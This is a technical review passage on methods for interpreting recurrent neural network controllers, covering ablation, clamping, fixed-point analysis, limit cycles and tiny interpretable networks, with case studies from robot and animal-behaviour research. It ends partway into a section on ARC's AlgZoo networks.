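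*Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* (Kobak, Brendel and colleagues, 2016) describes demixed PCA, a method for data with labelled conditions. The method looks for components that each reflect mainly one label while capturing much of the total activity. It uses one set of weights to compute a component and another to reconstruct the activity from it, as *Neuronal population representation of human emotional memory* explains.

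Demixed PCA needs repeated trials that the analyst can sort into conditions. For example, *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps* divides a maze into 20 positions per running direction, averages neural activity across trials for each position and set of goals, and then separates position from goal. A driving study could do the same with laps of a test track, using position along the loop and image noise level as labels. The method suits a continuous steering command less well, because the analyst would first have to divide it into bins.

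### Separating output-related dynamics from the rest

All these methods describe directions at a given moment. Other methods, mostly for brain recordings, fit a model of how activity evolves and divide the model's state into a part related to behaviour and a remainder. Kong, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Methods for Studying Latent Neural Activity Dynamics*, trace this approach to PSID, a 2021 method that looks for the part of past neural activity that best predicts future behaviour.

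*BRAID* (Vahidi, Sani and Shanechi, 2025) also includes measured inputs. Its model first learns states that predict behaviour, then further states for the neural activity that the behavioural states leave unexplained. *Dynamical Modeling of Behaviorally Relevant Spatiotemporal Patterns in Neural Imaging Data* (2025) applies the same two steps to brain images. Without the inputs, a model's estimate of the patterns that neurons generate can include patterns that come from the stimulus. A winding road could cause the same error in a model of a driving controller.

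Vahidi and colleagues tested BRAID on recordings from a monkey's motor cortex during reaching movements. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual values 200 milliseconds ahead, with and without the stage that learns behaviour first.

| Model | Behaviour, 16 states | Neural activity, 16 states | Behaviour, 64 states | Neural activity, 64 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour first | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
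| Neural activity only | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.42 |

With 16 states, the model that learned behaviour first predicted behaviour slightly better and neural activity clearly worse. With 64 states, the difference almost disappeared. Using behaviour to choose the states therefore helped predict behaviour when the model could keep only a few, which is also when joint PCA and hidden-only PCA differ most.

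Saha and colleagues instead learned a linear map for the networks that reported motion or colour. The map divides the hidden state into a block for motion, a block for colour and a remainder, and they trained a linear readout of each block to make the corresponding decision. Silencing the motion block reduced the accuracy of motion decisions from 87% to 51%, about chance, but colour decisions only to 84%. Silencing the colour block had roughly the opposite effect. When they shuffled the targets and learned the map again, the separation almost vanished, so the original separation was not an artefact of a flexible method.

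In that experiment, a rotation of the hidden space could not separate the two decisions, so hidden-only PCA, which is a rotation, could not separate them either. Silencing the remainder reduced both accuracies to 72%, so activity outside the blocks for a particular output can still affect that output.

For an artificial controller, the analyst also has the exact equations and need not estimate a model from recordings. *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (2026) uses the equations to calculate how a small push along each component of the activity would change the output at later times. In networks optimised to hold a memory with little activity, the components with the most variance were not the ones that most influenced the output. This calculation includes delayed effects, which the readout weights alone omit, but it is accurate only for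 small pushes.

### Fitting without the output and testing on held-out runs

To claim that the largest hidden components track the output, an analyst should keep the output out of the step that finds them and use it only to test them:

1. Remove the output from the hidden data, along with any rescaled or delayed copy of it, such as a motor neuron.
2. Set aside whole runs for testing before computing anything.
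3. On the remaining runs, compute the averages, the scaling factors and the principal components from the hidden units alone.
4. Still on those runs, fit the output to the first k scores. Choose any penalty on the weights by leaving out one run at a time.
5. Apply the averages, scaling factors, components and fitted weights unchanged to the test runs, and compute R² for each k.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with the output shifted in time, and then with k directions from partial least squares in place of the principal components.

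The shifted output gives a baseline for step 5. The comparison with partial least squares shows how much predictive performance the analyst loses by ranking directions by variance. An analyst who needs a single value of k can use a common rule described by Wu and Pillow and take the smallest number of dimensions whose cross-validated performance is within one standard error of the best.

Held-out laps of the same loop are a weak test, because a unit that responds to a landmark may predict the steering on those laps too. Testing on a different road is better. If only one loop is available, the analyst can at least compare the result with a baseline that predicts the steering without using the network, from the average steering at the same point on the other laps.

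In the worked example with independent units, this procedure shows that one principal component explains 90% of the variance with an R² of 0, and two explain 100% with an R² of 1. Partial least squares reaches an R² of 1 with a single direction. With joint PCA and a = 2, the first component would have explained 65% of the variance and correlated perfectly with the output.

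## Testing what the hidden units do while the controller runs

Suppose that one hidden unit of a lane-keeping controller copies the curvature of the road but cannot affect the output, because its readout weight is zero and it sends nothing to the other units. A second unit also copies the curvature, and the controller uses this unit to steer. On a winding road, the two units have identical activity, and both track the steering command almost perfectly. The first unit does so only because the road determines both its activity and the steering.

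An analyst can tell the two units apart by fixing each in turn at a constant value. The car drives exactly as before when the first, idle unit is fixed, but fails to turn at the next bend when the second is. Longer recordings and tests on held-out roads don't distinguish the units, because the idle unit predicts the steering there just as well as the other.

In this example, the analyst could also find the idle unit by reading its weights. But in most trained controllers, nearly every unit has some path to the output through other units, and the strength of that path changes with the hidden state. The analyst then can't tell from the weights alone whether a unit is idle.

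### Ablation, clamping and small perturbations

Analysts intervene on hidden units in three main ways:

- Ablation, which Hasani and colleagues used to check their ranking of LSTM cells, removes a unit's signal by setting its activity to zero or to its average. It tests whether the controller needs the unit.
- Clamping holds a unit at a chosen value. Suppose that an analyst clamps a unit at the level it normally reaches on sharp left bends, and the car veers left on a straight road. The unit's activity is then enough to cause a left turn.
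- A small perturbation, or kick, changes the hidden state once, from h to h + εδ, where δ is a direction and ε a size. The controller then runs on, and the analyst watches whether the disturbance dies out, grows or persists.

The effect of ablating a unit depends on the value it is fixed at. If a unit's activity always lies between 0.8 and 1.0 and its readout weight is 2, setting it to zero shifts the output by about 1.8, although the unit's normal variation changes the output by at most 0.4. The car may crash because of this constant shift, even if the variation carries no useful signal. Fixing the unit at 0.9 instead removes only the variation.

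Setting hidden units to their average values can also be misleading. If two units trace a circle while the controller runs, their average is the centre of the circle, a state that the network never visits. The controller's behaviour from that state may be poor evidence of how it normally operates.

Redundancy can hide a unit's role. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports an example in Ouro, a language model that runs the same layers several times. After one direction was removed from its internal state during the second loop, Ouro still gave all 42 of its original answers, because the later loops rebuilt the missing content. Removing a ten-dimensional set of directions at the same place left only 6 of the 42 answers unchanged. A recurrent controller also applies the same update repeatedly, so a narrow ablation could fail to show an effect for the same reason.

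The environment can also compensate for a silenced unit. Suppose a crosswind pushes a car sideways at 10 centimetres per second, and the controller steers back at 2 centimetres per second for each centimetre the car is from the lane centre. The car settles 5 centimetres off centre, where the two speeds cancel. Two hidden units each supply half of the steering. If the analyst silences one of them in replay, the steering command falls by half. If the analyst silences it while the car is driving, the car drifts until it is 10 centimetres off centre, where the command returns to exactly its old value. An analyst who compared only the settled steering before and after would wrongly conclude that the unit did nothing, because its effect appears in the offset, which doubled.

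### Finding fixed points and linearising around them

Interventions show what a unit or direction does, and an analysis of the dynamics can explain why. Its usual starting point is the set of fixed points, the hidden states that the update leaves unchanged. Most researchers find them with a method that Sussillo and Barak published in 2013:

1. Hold the observation constant, often at zero, so that the update becomes h(t+1) = F(h(t)).
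2. Define the speed of a state as q(h) = |F(h) − h|², the squared distance that the state moves in one step.
3. Start from many hidden states and adjust each one by gradient descent until q stops falling.
4. Keep the states whose speed is below a cut-off and merge near-duplicates.
5. At each remaining point h*, compute the Jacobian J. Its entry in row i and column j gives the change in unit i's next activity per small change in unit j's current activity.
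6. Find the eigenvalues of J.

Close to a fixed point, the network behaves almost like a linear system:

h(t+1) − h* ≈ J·(h(t) − h*)

Each step therefore multiplies a displacement from the fixed point along an eigenvector by the eigenvalue λ. The displacement shrinks if |λ| is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. A pair of complex eigenvalues means the state also rotates. A fixed point is an attractor if all its eigenvalues have magnitudes below 1, and a saddle if some are below 1 and others above.

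The simplest example is a single unit with the update h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t)). It has fixed points at 0 and about ±0.96. At 0, the derivative is 2, so any small activity doubles at each step. At ±0.96, the derivative is 0.17, so a small disturbance shrinks to about a sixth of its size at each step. The unit can therefore store one of two values.

Each eigenvalue λ also gives the time over which the network retains information along the corresponding direction, τ = 1/|ln|λ|| steps. As with an LSTM's forget gate, a value of 0.9 corresponds to about 0.3 seconds at 30 steps a second. An eigenvalue of 0.99 looks almost the same on a plot, but its direction retains information about ten times as long.

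Which fixed points the search finds depends on its starting states. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) samples these from the states the trained network visits, so that the results relate to its operation. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) uses 10,000 such states. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) starts from six points per mode of activity, all close to that mode's average, and could miss fixed points farther away.

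The cut-offs vary too. The study of rhythm switching accepts a fixed point when q is below 10⁻¹⁰, so the state moves less than 0.00001 per step. *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space* (2024) uses 10⁻⁸ and counts slow points as well as true fixed points. Slow points are useful because a state may linger near one for longer than the task lasts. Linearising around a slow point works well as long as the remaining drift is small compared with the movement that J describes.

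*Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021) bases the method on the Hartman–Grobman theorem, which guarantees that a system and its linearisation behave qualitatively alike near a fixed point unless an eigenvalue has a magnitude of exactly 1. This exception matters because a direction that stores a value indefinitely has such an eigenvalue, but the paper reports that it has not caused major problems in practice.

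A large enough kick can push the state from one attractor's basin into another's. Almani and colleagues review a similar finding in mice preparing to lick left or right, where experimenters used light to briefly disturb activity in a motor area. The activity returned to its previous course on trials where the mouse then chose correctly, but had switched to the course for the other choice on trials where it chose wrongly.

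### Analysing the controller together with its environment

A fixed point calculated with constant input describes the controller isolated from its task. When the controller runs in closed loop, the stability of its hidden state also depends on the environment.

Consider a controller with one hidden unit that balances a pole. Without control, the pole's tilt s grows by 10% per step. The unit's activity h pushes against the tilt:

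s(t+1) = 1.1·s(t) − h(t)

h(t+1) = 0.5·h(t) + k·s(t)

Here k is the weight from the observed tilt to the hidden unit. The table compares the eigenvalue of the controller on its own with those of the whole loop.

| k | Controller alone | Controller and pole | Magnitude of the largest | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.1 and 0.5 | 1.10 | The pole falls |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 ± 0.1i | 0.81 | The tilt dies out |
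| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 ± 0.71i | 1.07 | The pole swings ever wider |

The recurrent dynamics are the same in all three rows, and someone who analyzed only the controller would conclude that each one is stable. Only the joint eigenvalues show that two of the three controllers fail.

*Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments* (2025) extends this point to training. It reports that tracking the eigenvalues of the coupled system, not those of the network alone, reveals the stages of learning. Networks trained in open loop learned in fundamentally different ways from those trained in closed loop, even when they had the same architecture and reached the same final solution.

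### Fixed points in pendulum controllers

Huang, Singh and Rajan (2024), in *Learning Dynamics and Geometry in Recurrent Neural Controllers*, followed the fixed points of a controller as it learned to balance a pendulum. The controllers were plain recurrent networks with 64 hidden units. The researchers trained them by reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions and receives a reward for good results. Training took 100 updates of 1,024 simulation steps each. One version observed the pendulum's angle and speed. The other observed only the angle, so it had to infer the speed from earlier angles.

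In the version that observed only the angle, the hidden state came to lie on a ring in the plane of the first two principal components, and its position on the ring matched the pendulum's angle. During training, a stable fixed point moved across the state space and approached the point on the ring that represents upright. Later, an unstable fixed point appeared and moved to the point that represents hanging down. The pendulum itself has the opposite stabilities, since it falls away from upright and comes to rest hanging down.

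Across five training runs, reward was higher the closer the stable fixed point was to its final position. The researchers conclude that the geometry of the hidden state is directly linked to performance. But training time is a common cause of both, like the road in the opening example. They compared the fixed point's distance from its final position with the reward's distance from its final value. Both distances are zero at the end of training by construction, and they would tend to shrink together even if neither affected the other.

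The only evidence for the ring is a projection. Analysis of the dynamics supports the fixed points and gives stronger evidence about how the network works, but Huang and colleagues did not intervene on those points. They could have added a small constant input to shift the stable fixed point in a trained controller, then measured whether the pendulum leans and the reward falls.

### Limit cycles in agents that repeat a task

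When a controller walks or repeats a route, its state may settle into a limit cycle, a closed path that it returns to after a small disturbance. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, by Li, Wu and colleagues, examines such cycles in agents that learn mazes and arcade games. The agents used plain recurrent networks, gated recurrent units (GRUs, a simpler relative of the LSTM) or Mamba, a state-space model.

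In the maze task, an agent moves through a 10-by-10 grid and sees only the 3-by-3 area around it. When it reaches the goal, it goes back to the start, but its hidden state carries over, so it can use what it found on earlier attempts. After a few attempts, the agent repeats the same route, and its hidden state traces a loop.

A loop in a PCA plot may not be a real cycle, so Li and colleagues measured the gap between the loop's start and end in the full hidden space. The gap was about 0.00001, so the loops are real, but they could still be unstable or a passive response to repeated observations.

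**Stability.** To test stability, the researchers ran each agent twice from almost identical states and tracked the distance δ between the two runs, counting both the hidden state and the environment. The finite-time Lyapunov indicator is the average rate at which this distance grows:

λ = 1/(K − 1) · Σ ln( δ(t+k+1) / δ(t+k) ), with k running from 0 to K − 1

The intermediate distances cancel, so only the first and last matter:

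λ = ln( δ(t+K) / δ(t) ) / (K − 1)

With the researchers' horizon of K = 1,000, an indicator of −0.01 means the distance shrank by a factor of about 22,000. Trained agents had negative indicators, while random networks had positive ones, meaning that small differences grew. The published comparisons cover a GRU in mazes, and both a GRU and a Mamba model in the game Jumper. For plain recurrent networks, the evidence consists of loops in PCA plots.

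Comparison with random networks is less informative than it looks, because a random network with small enough weights also pulls nearby states together. A positive indicator therefore partly depends on how large the researchers made the random weights.

The negative values also suggest that something corrects the cycle's timing. Without that correction, a disturbance along the path would leave the cycle permanently early or late, and the indicator would approach zero over a long run instead of staying clearly negative. In these tasks, the repeated return to the start could correct the timing by sending the network the same observations at the same point in each round.

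Li and colleagues also perturbed the hidden state directly by adding random noise to all units. In the mazes and most games, the state soon returned to its loop, but it took much longer in two games, Bossfight and Bigfish. Both contain moving enemies or fish that the agent does not control, so its observations repeat less exactly.

**Replay and self-sustaining cycles.** One experiment shows why the closed loop matters. The researchers started the network from 100,000 random hidden states and, for each one, fed it the same recorded sequence of observations on repeat for 1,000 steps. Many of the states settled into stable loops. The researchers then checked whether the actions along each loop matched those that had produced the recorded observations. Most did not, and the researchers called these loops "ghost orbits" because they were stable in replay but would break down once the agent's own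 actions determined what it saw. Loops that passed the test existed only in trained networks.

**Linearisation along the loop.** For one GRU agent, Li and colleagues computed the eigenvalues of a local linear approximation at 50 points around its loop and found that all of them indicated contraction. This evidence is weaker. The approximation leaves out the observations and, as written, has the form of a plain recurrent network. Contraction at each point also doesn't guarantee contraction around the whole loop. Take the matrices

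A = [0.5, 2; 0, 0.5] and B = [0.5, 0; 2, 0.5]

where a semicolon separates the rows. Both have only the eigenvalue 0.5, yet applying one after the other gives a matrix with an eigenvalue of about 4.5. A network that alternated between them would amplify a disturbance at every round. The eigenvalues of the product of all 50 Jacobians, with the actual observations included, would settle the question.

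**Transplanting a hidden state.** The clearest causal result comes from a GRU agent in the mazes. It normally needs about 250 steps to explore and settle on a good route. When the researchers started it with a hidden state copied from a run that had already settled into a loop, it needed about 50 steps.

They then tested which part of the copied state mattered. They had used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the most strongly correlated directions in two datasets, to match directions in the hidden space with features of the agent's route. The agent still needed about 50 steps when they randomised all but the best-matched directions, but it again needed about 250 when they randomised only those.

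The change in exploration time is independent evidence that the directions encode the route, so using the behaviour to find them is not circular here.

All of this concerns repetitive tasks, and the researchers note that other controllers might settle at fixed points or behave chaotically. On a closed test track, a lane-keeping controller would receive nearly the same views in the same order every lap, so a loop in its hidden state would be expected and would not show that the controller generates a cycle of its own.

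### Pushes and ablations in a legged robot

Walking is a useful test because a controller can seem to work on flat ground and still fail when the robot is pushed. In *A Population-Level Analysis of Neural Dynamics in Robust Legged Robots*, Rush, Heckman and colleagues (2023) compared two controllers for a simulated four-legged robot, each with a 128-cell LSTM that helps set the torques of 12 joints. Training propagated errors back through 16 time steps in one controller and 4 in the other. The 16-step controller reliably withstood sideways pushes of up to 3 or 3.5 times body weight, depending on the direction. The 4-step controller's limits were 1.5 and 2.5 times body weight.

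With the input set to zero, the robust controller had three fixed points: two attractors and a saddle between them. The fragile controller had seven: two attractors, four saddles and one marginally stable point. When the researchers removed the sensory input and commanded the robots to stand still, the robot with the robust controller balanced quietly, while the one with the fragile controller kept stepping in place. The researchers attribute the stepping to the fragile controller's more complicated set of fixed points.

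That explanation is based on two controllers, and nobody changed the fixed points to see whether the stepping stopped. The LSTM's input was not quite zero during the standing test, because the layers before it add constants.

The same analysis shows how a projection can mislead even when the fixed points are correct. Arrows drawn in the plane of the first two principal components suggested a simple pull towards the two attractors, but the actual hidden states spiralled because they left the plane on the way.

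Rush, Heckman and colleagues (2024) added interventions in *Neural dynamics of robust legged robots*. They trained a controller on rough terrain with random shoves, then pushed the robot sideways with a force of 3.5 times its body weight for 80 milliseconds while it walked at 2 metres per second. They timed the push for the start of the gait cycle, when the robot recovers most reliably. Averaged over the whole cycle, it recovered from only 54% of such pushes.

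During the push, the researchers fixed selected signals, setting sensor readings to a neutral value and holding recurrent units at their average over a normal gait cycle.

| Signals fixed | Robots that recovered |
|---|---|
| None | 98–100% |
| Pitch rate | 99% |
| Roll rate | 12% |
| Sideways velocity | 0% |
| Four hidden units at the LSTM's output | 42% |
| Seven memory cells at the LSTM's input | 3% |

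Fixing the roll rate had no visible effect on undisturbed walking. Even with every recurrent unit fixed, the robot kept walking, though at 1.6 metres per second. Ablation without a push would therefore have suggested that the recurrent state mainly adds some speed.

The two groups of recurrent units came from different searches. A robust robot recovers by swinging its right hind leg outwards, so the researchers first looked for units that drive the torque of that hip. They multiplied each unit's activity by the gradient of the torque with respect to that activity. They then ablated the four hidden units whose values changed most after a push.

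This method worked poorly for the memory cells, whose effect on the hip is less direct. There are also about 95 billion ways to choose seven cells out of 128, far too many to test. The researchers instead ran 400 trials with eight random cells fixed in each, then kept adding eight more to each set until all 128 were fixed. Seven cells stood out because robots failed unusually often when any of them was in the set.

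The gradient method had flagged only two of the seven cells. Holding these seven fixed in a further test gave the 3% recovery rate, whereas random sets had to include nearly all 128 cells to lower recovery as much. The five cells that the gradient method did not flag matter for recovery but do not drive the hip movement that had seemed to explain it.

These results are causal, but they cover only one trained controller and one type of push. Fixing the units at their averages also moves the hidden state towards the centre of its usual loop, where it never is during normal walking. Some of the failures could come from that unfamiliar state rather than the loss of a signal.

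The researchers also pushed the walking robot's recurrent state along its principal components. A push along the first component permanently shifted the gait's timing when it pointed in the direction the state was already moving. The same push had no lasting effect when it pointed across the direction of movement, so testing only at that moment would have underestimated the first component's influence. A push along the fourth component had little effect. The lasting shift would be expected of a rhythm whose timing is not set from outside, unlike the strongly corrected loops in the maze agents.

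In *From Data-Fitting to Discovery* (Rush, Jayaram and Humbert, 2023), a sudden change in body velocity pushed the recurrent state off its loop, and the state returned within one to two gait cycles. The researchers take this to confirm a stable limit cycle. It shows that the robot and controller are stable together, in a single simulated robot. Because the recurrent state follows the sensors, it could have returned to its loop only because the body had regained its balance.

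### Rotations in a robot-arm controller

Chen, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Neural Population Dynamics through Robotic Analog*, studied a 512-unit LSTM that controls a flexible physical arm with 12 artificial muscles. After training in simulation, it moved the arm to within 5 millimetres of its targets without further training. The researchers wanted to know what rotations in the hidden state do, because similar rotations appear in the motor cortex of monkeys reaching for a target.

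To find the rotations, they reduced the activity to 30 principal components and applied jPCA. This method fits a rule of the form

dx/dt = M·x

where M is skew-symmetric, meaning that each entry is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal. Such a matrix can only rotate the state, so jPCA always returns rotations, and the question is how well they fit. Chen and colleagues compared the fit with artificial data that had the same covariances across units, conditions and time. The real activity fitted significantly better, which makes it unlikely that smoothness alone produced the rotations, as it can with ordinary PCA. Networks without recurrence rotated much less.

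Other findings from the same recordings are less secure. During the first 1.2 seconds, before the main movement, the activity varied along a direction nearly at right angles to its main direction afterwards. But the researchers measured this angle in the 30-dimensional space, where two random directions are typically about 80 degrees apart, so an angle close to 90 degrees could easily arise by chance.

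They also fitted a linear rule to successive hidden states and reported an R² of 0.9 to 1.0. A high R² is easy to get when activity is smooth. For a 4-second weave recorded at 30 steps a second, predicting no change from one step to the next gives an R² of 0.997. The LSTM's exact Jacobian, which anyone with the weights can compute, would have been a better basis for the analysis.

In the first intervention, the researchers converted the axis with the strongest rotation into a pattern across all 512 units and held the recurrent layer at that pattern for 60 steps. The arm moved roughly at right angles to the target direction. The researchers conclude that the rotations produce sideways corrections that keep the reach on course.

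This is a form of clamping, so it shows that the pattern can move the arm sideways. However, a constant pattern does not rotate, and the network never holds it during a real reach. In three dimensions, a random direction also falls within 30 degrees of a right angle to any given direction half the time. Chen and colleagues report more consistent angles than that, but replaying other patterns of the same size would show whether the sideways movement is specific to the rotation. Testing the claim about corrections would require knocking the arm off course and checking whether it recovers less well without the rotation.

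A second intervention tested whether reaching depends on the units involved in the rotation. The researchers scored each unit by how strongly it contributes to the rotating plane and how closely its activity follows the phase of the rotation, then cut the connections of the highest-scoring units. This increased the reaching error more than cutting the same kind of connections at random.

Removing units to disrupt the rotation can also remove other signals those units carry. The directions that best predict the movement towards the target accounted for 80 to 90% of the target-related signal, while the rotating directions accounted for less than 15%. A high-scoring unit might therefore matter because it contributes to the predictive directions. Units that take a large part in the rotation may also be more active than average, and removing more active units disturbs the output more, whatever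 they encode. A fairer comparison would remove random units with the same average activity and equally strong output weights.

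## Very small recurrent networks and how completely they can be explained

The interventions on the legged robot and the robot arm explained parts of LSTMs with 128 and 512 units. In a circuit of one or two neurons, an analyst can work out every possible behaviour from the equations. The cognitive scientist Randall Beer did this in 1995 for continuous-time recurrent networks, the family that includes the lane-keeping study's CT-RNN.

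### Circuits of one and two neurons

A single neuron in such a network follows the equation

τ · dy/dt = −y + w·σ(y) + I

Here y is the neuron's activity and σ(y) = 1/(1 + e^(−y)) is its output, which lies between 0 and 1. The weight w belongs to the neuron's connection to itself, and I is everything else that reaches the neuron, including a constant bias. The activity stops changing when

I = y − w·σ(y)

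The slope of σ never exceeds 1/4. Therefore, if w is below 4, the right-hand side always rises with y, and every input has exactly one fixed point. If w is above 4, the right-hand side falls over a middle range of y, and some inputs have three fixed points, two stable and an unstable one between them.

With w = 8, the right-hand side turns at y = ±1.76, which corresponds to inputs of −5.07 and −2.93. This gives three cases:

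- If the input is below −5.07, the neuron switches off and its output goes to nearly 0.
- If the input is above −2.93, the neuron switches on and its output goes to nearly 1.
- If the input lies in between, the neuron stays in whichever state it was in. At an input of −4, its output is either 0.02 or 0.98.

The neuron can therefore store one bit, and the analyst knows exactly which inputs flip it.

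The inputs −5.07 and −2.93 are bifurcations, parameter values at which fixed points appear or vanish. Each can be reached by changing the input alone, so it has codimension 1. The two merge at w = 4 and I = −2, a point with codimension 2 because reaching it requires setting both parameters. *The Global Structure of Codimension-2 Local Bifurcations in Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021) extends the theory from codimension 1 to codimension 2, as part of an effort to replace the study of isolated circuits with general theory.

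Two of these neurons, each with w = 8 and the same time constant, can be connected so that neuron 1 excites neuron 2 with weight c and neuron 2 inhibits neuron 1 with weight −c. The biases give each neuron an input of −4 when its partner's output is one half. A partner that is fully on or fully off moves that input up or down by c/2.

If c = 1, each neuron's input stays between −4.5 and −3.5, which is not enough to flip it. Each neuron keeps its own state, so the circuit has four stable states and stores two bits.

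If c = 6, the inputs swing between about −7 and −1, and the circuit cannot come to rest. Suppose that both neurons start in the off state:

1. Neuron 2 is off, so neuron 1 receives about −1 and switches on.
2. Neuron 1 is now on, so neuron 2 receives about −1 and switches on.
3. Neuron 2 now inhibits neuron 1, which receives about −7 and switches off.
4. Without excitation from neuron 1, neuron 2 receives about −7 and switches off, which returns the circuit to its starting state.

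The circuit switches from holding a state to oscillating at c ≈ 2.2, where one fully active neuron is just able to push the other past its threshold. Slightly above this value, the circuit lingers near each of its four former resting states, so its period can be much longer than either neuron's time constant. Calculating the exact period still requires a numerical simulation.

The same two-neuron wiring diagram, including which connection excites and which inhibits, can produce either memory or rhythm. Even for a circuit this small, an analyst therefore needs the values of the weights to know what it does.

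### Walking controllers with three to five neurons

Central pattern generators (CPGs), which are circuits that produce a rhythm, can control walking through a similar chain of switches. In the first part of *Evolution and Analysis of Model CPGs for Walking*, Chiel, Beer and Gallagher (1999) introduced the dynamical module, a group of neurons that switch together from one nearly stable state to another.

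In the second part, Beer, Chiel and Gallagher (1999) applied this idea to three populations of evolved controllers for a simulated walking body, with three, four or five neurons each. They could break down the ten best controllers of each size into dynamical modules. Each module had several stable configurations, and the walking rhythm was a closed chain in which each module destabilised the next. In the two-neuron example, each neuron is a one-dimensional module. Such modules were also common in the evolved controllers, and the researchers could assign some of them a specific role.

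However, three of their findings limit what an analyst can say about a single neuron:

- The grouping often changed within one walking cycle, so a neuron could belong to different modules at different times. A fixed label for that neuron would be wrong for part of every step.
- Controllers that walked well differed widely in their connections and parameters. The researchers explain this by degeneracy: many sets of parameters produce the same dynamics, many dynamics produce the same behaviour, and many behaviours earn the same score. A neuron-by-neuron account of one controller may therefore not apply to the next, even when both follow the same general principles.
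- The researchers needed an analysis of the body's mechanics to relate neural activity to walking. The equations of the circuit were not enough.

Walking performance improved with the number of interneurons, the neurons between input and output. But the researchers saw no compelling reason to expect that circuits with more interneurons would still break down into functional parts, unless some other constraint favoured it. Their sample consists of the most successful controllers at each size, so it doesn't show whether mediocre ones are equally easy to break down this way.

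### Tiny networks that predict choices

*Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (Ji-An, Benna and Mattar, 2025) uses small networks to describe how animals and people solve a task, whereas the evolved controllers solved a task set by their designers. Each network learned to predict an individual subject's next choice from that subject's earlier choices and rewards, and it outputs the probability of each option.

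In the simplest task, reversal learning, a monkey repeatedly chooses between two options. One pays off 70% of the time and the other 30%, and these probabilities swap without warning. The two-stage task adds intermediate states, and each choice usually leads to a particular one. In the hardest of the animal tasks, the link between choices and intermediate states also reverses from time to time.

The table shows how many units gave the best predictions, or predictions statistically as good as the best.

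| Task | Subjects | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal learning | 2 monkeys | 2 |
| Two-stage | 4 rats | 2 |
| Two-stage with reversing links | 17 mice | 4 |
| Three options with reversals | 1,010 people | 5–20 |
| Four options with drifting rewards | 918 people | 5–20 |
| Two-stage with choices at both stages | 1,961 people | 5–20 |

The units are GRUs. In the animal tasks, these networks predicted choices better than over 30 models from psychology, including ideal observers with full knowledge of the task. As a check, the researchers simulated subjects with known strategies, and the best network had as many units as the true model had variables. This suggests that the number of units is a reasonable estimate of how many quantities a subject tracks.

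**Reading a one-unit network.** With one unit and two options, a single number describes the network's state completely. Ji-An and colleagues use the logit, the logarithm of the odds of choosing option A over option B:

L(t) = log( P(A) / P(B) )

They plot the change in preference, L(t+1) − L(t), against L(t), with one point per trial and one colour for each combination of choice and reward. Reversal learning has four combinations, so the points form four curves. Where a curve crosses zero, that combination leaves the preference unchanged. The lane-keeping plots lack this information because they show activity against output and leave out the rule that updates the activity.

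Suppose that a rewarded choice of A moves the preference 30% of the way towards L = 3. The curve is then a straight line:

L(t+1) − L(t) = 0.3 · (3 − L(t))

A subject at L = −2 has a 12% probability of choosing A. After one unexpected reward for A, L rises by 1.5 to −0.5, and the probability rises to 38%. If L is already 3, another reward does not change it.

Different strategies produce different curves. A model-free learner, which adjusts the value of each option directly from rewards, changes its preference most after an unexpected reward. If its choices go unrewarded, it drifts towards indifference. A Bayesian learner, which estimates which option is currently better, changes little when it is confident. It also treats an unrewarded choice of A exactly like a rewarded choice of B, because each outcome has a 30% probability if A is better and a 70% probability if B is. Two pairs of its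 curves therefore coincide.

In the one-unit network fitted to one of the monkeys, the curves for unrewarded A and rewarded B did not coincide, and unrewarded trials pulled the preference towards indifference. The monkey's behaviour therefore looked more like model-free learning. But the curves also revealed features that none of the psychological models included:

- The curves bent, so the speed of learning depended on the current preference.
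- At extreme preferences, the two curves for unrewarded choices separated, which indicates that the tendency to repeat a choice also depended on the current preference.
- The stable preference after repeated rewards was stronger for one option than for the other.

In the two-stage task, rewards that followed an unusual transition moved several rats and mice towards indifference, whereas the standard models predict a stronger preference for one option. Animals that showed this effect more strongly tended to perform better (correlation of 0.62).

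With two units, the logit alone no longer describes the network's state, so Ji-An and colleagues plotted the state with one axis per unit and arrows showing how it changed on each trial. In a monkey's network, the value of an unrewarded option drifted towards the value of the other option rather than towards zero. When the researchers added this rule to a standard learning model, the model predicted the monkey's choices nearly as well as the two-unit network did. The rule's success outside the network is good evidence that they had understood what the network added to the standard model.

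For larger networks, the analysis approximated each change in preference as a weighted sum of the current preferences. This linear approximation leaves out the kind of bends that made the one-unit plots informative. The networks for humans, which have up to 20 units, are therefore explained less completely than those for monkeys.

The same plots also work on a network that performs a task itself. Ji-An and colleagues trained a recurrent agent to earn as much reward as possible in the two-stage task. Its plots resembled those of a Bayesian learner, whereas earlier work had interpreted such agents as planning with a model of the task. The agent showed several parallel curves per input instead of one, because its hidden state also retained traces of earlier inputs.

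One-unit and two-unit networks have about 40 to 80 parameters, compared with 2 to 10 in the psychological models, so they need more data, 500 to 3,000 trials per subject, before they predict better than those models. In the hardest mouse task, the researchers cut the number of trials needed from 3,000 to 350 by first training a large network on all subjects and then training small ones to imitate it. A plot can still show a 40-parameter network in full if the network's state is a single number.

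### AlgZoo and the standard of a full explanation

The plots of choice behaviour describe what a tiny network does, but analysts make them by running the network. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies the theory of AI alignment, sets a harder standard. It published AlgZoo, a collection of test cases for researchers who hope to understand neural networks completely. The networks in AlgZoo have 8 to 1,408 parameters and perform simple algorithmic tasks.

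The networks that ARC has studied longest read a sequence of numbers, one at a time, and report the position of the second-largest. They are plain recurrent networks without biases:

h(t) = ReLU( W_h·h(t−1) + W_x·x(t) )

ReLU leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. After the last number, a readout computes one score per position, and the position with the highest score is the answer. With d hidden units and n numbers, the network has d² + d + d·n parameters.

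| Hidden units | Numbers in the sequence | Parameters | Accuracy | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
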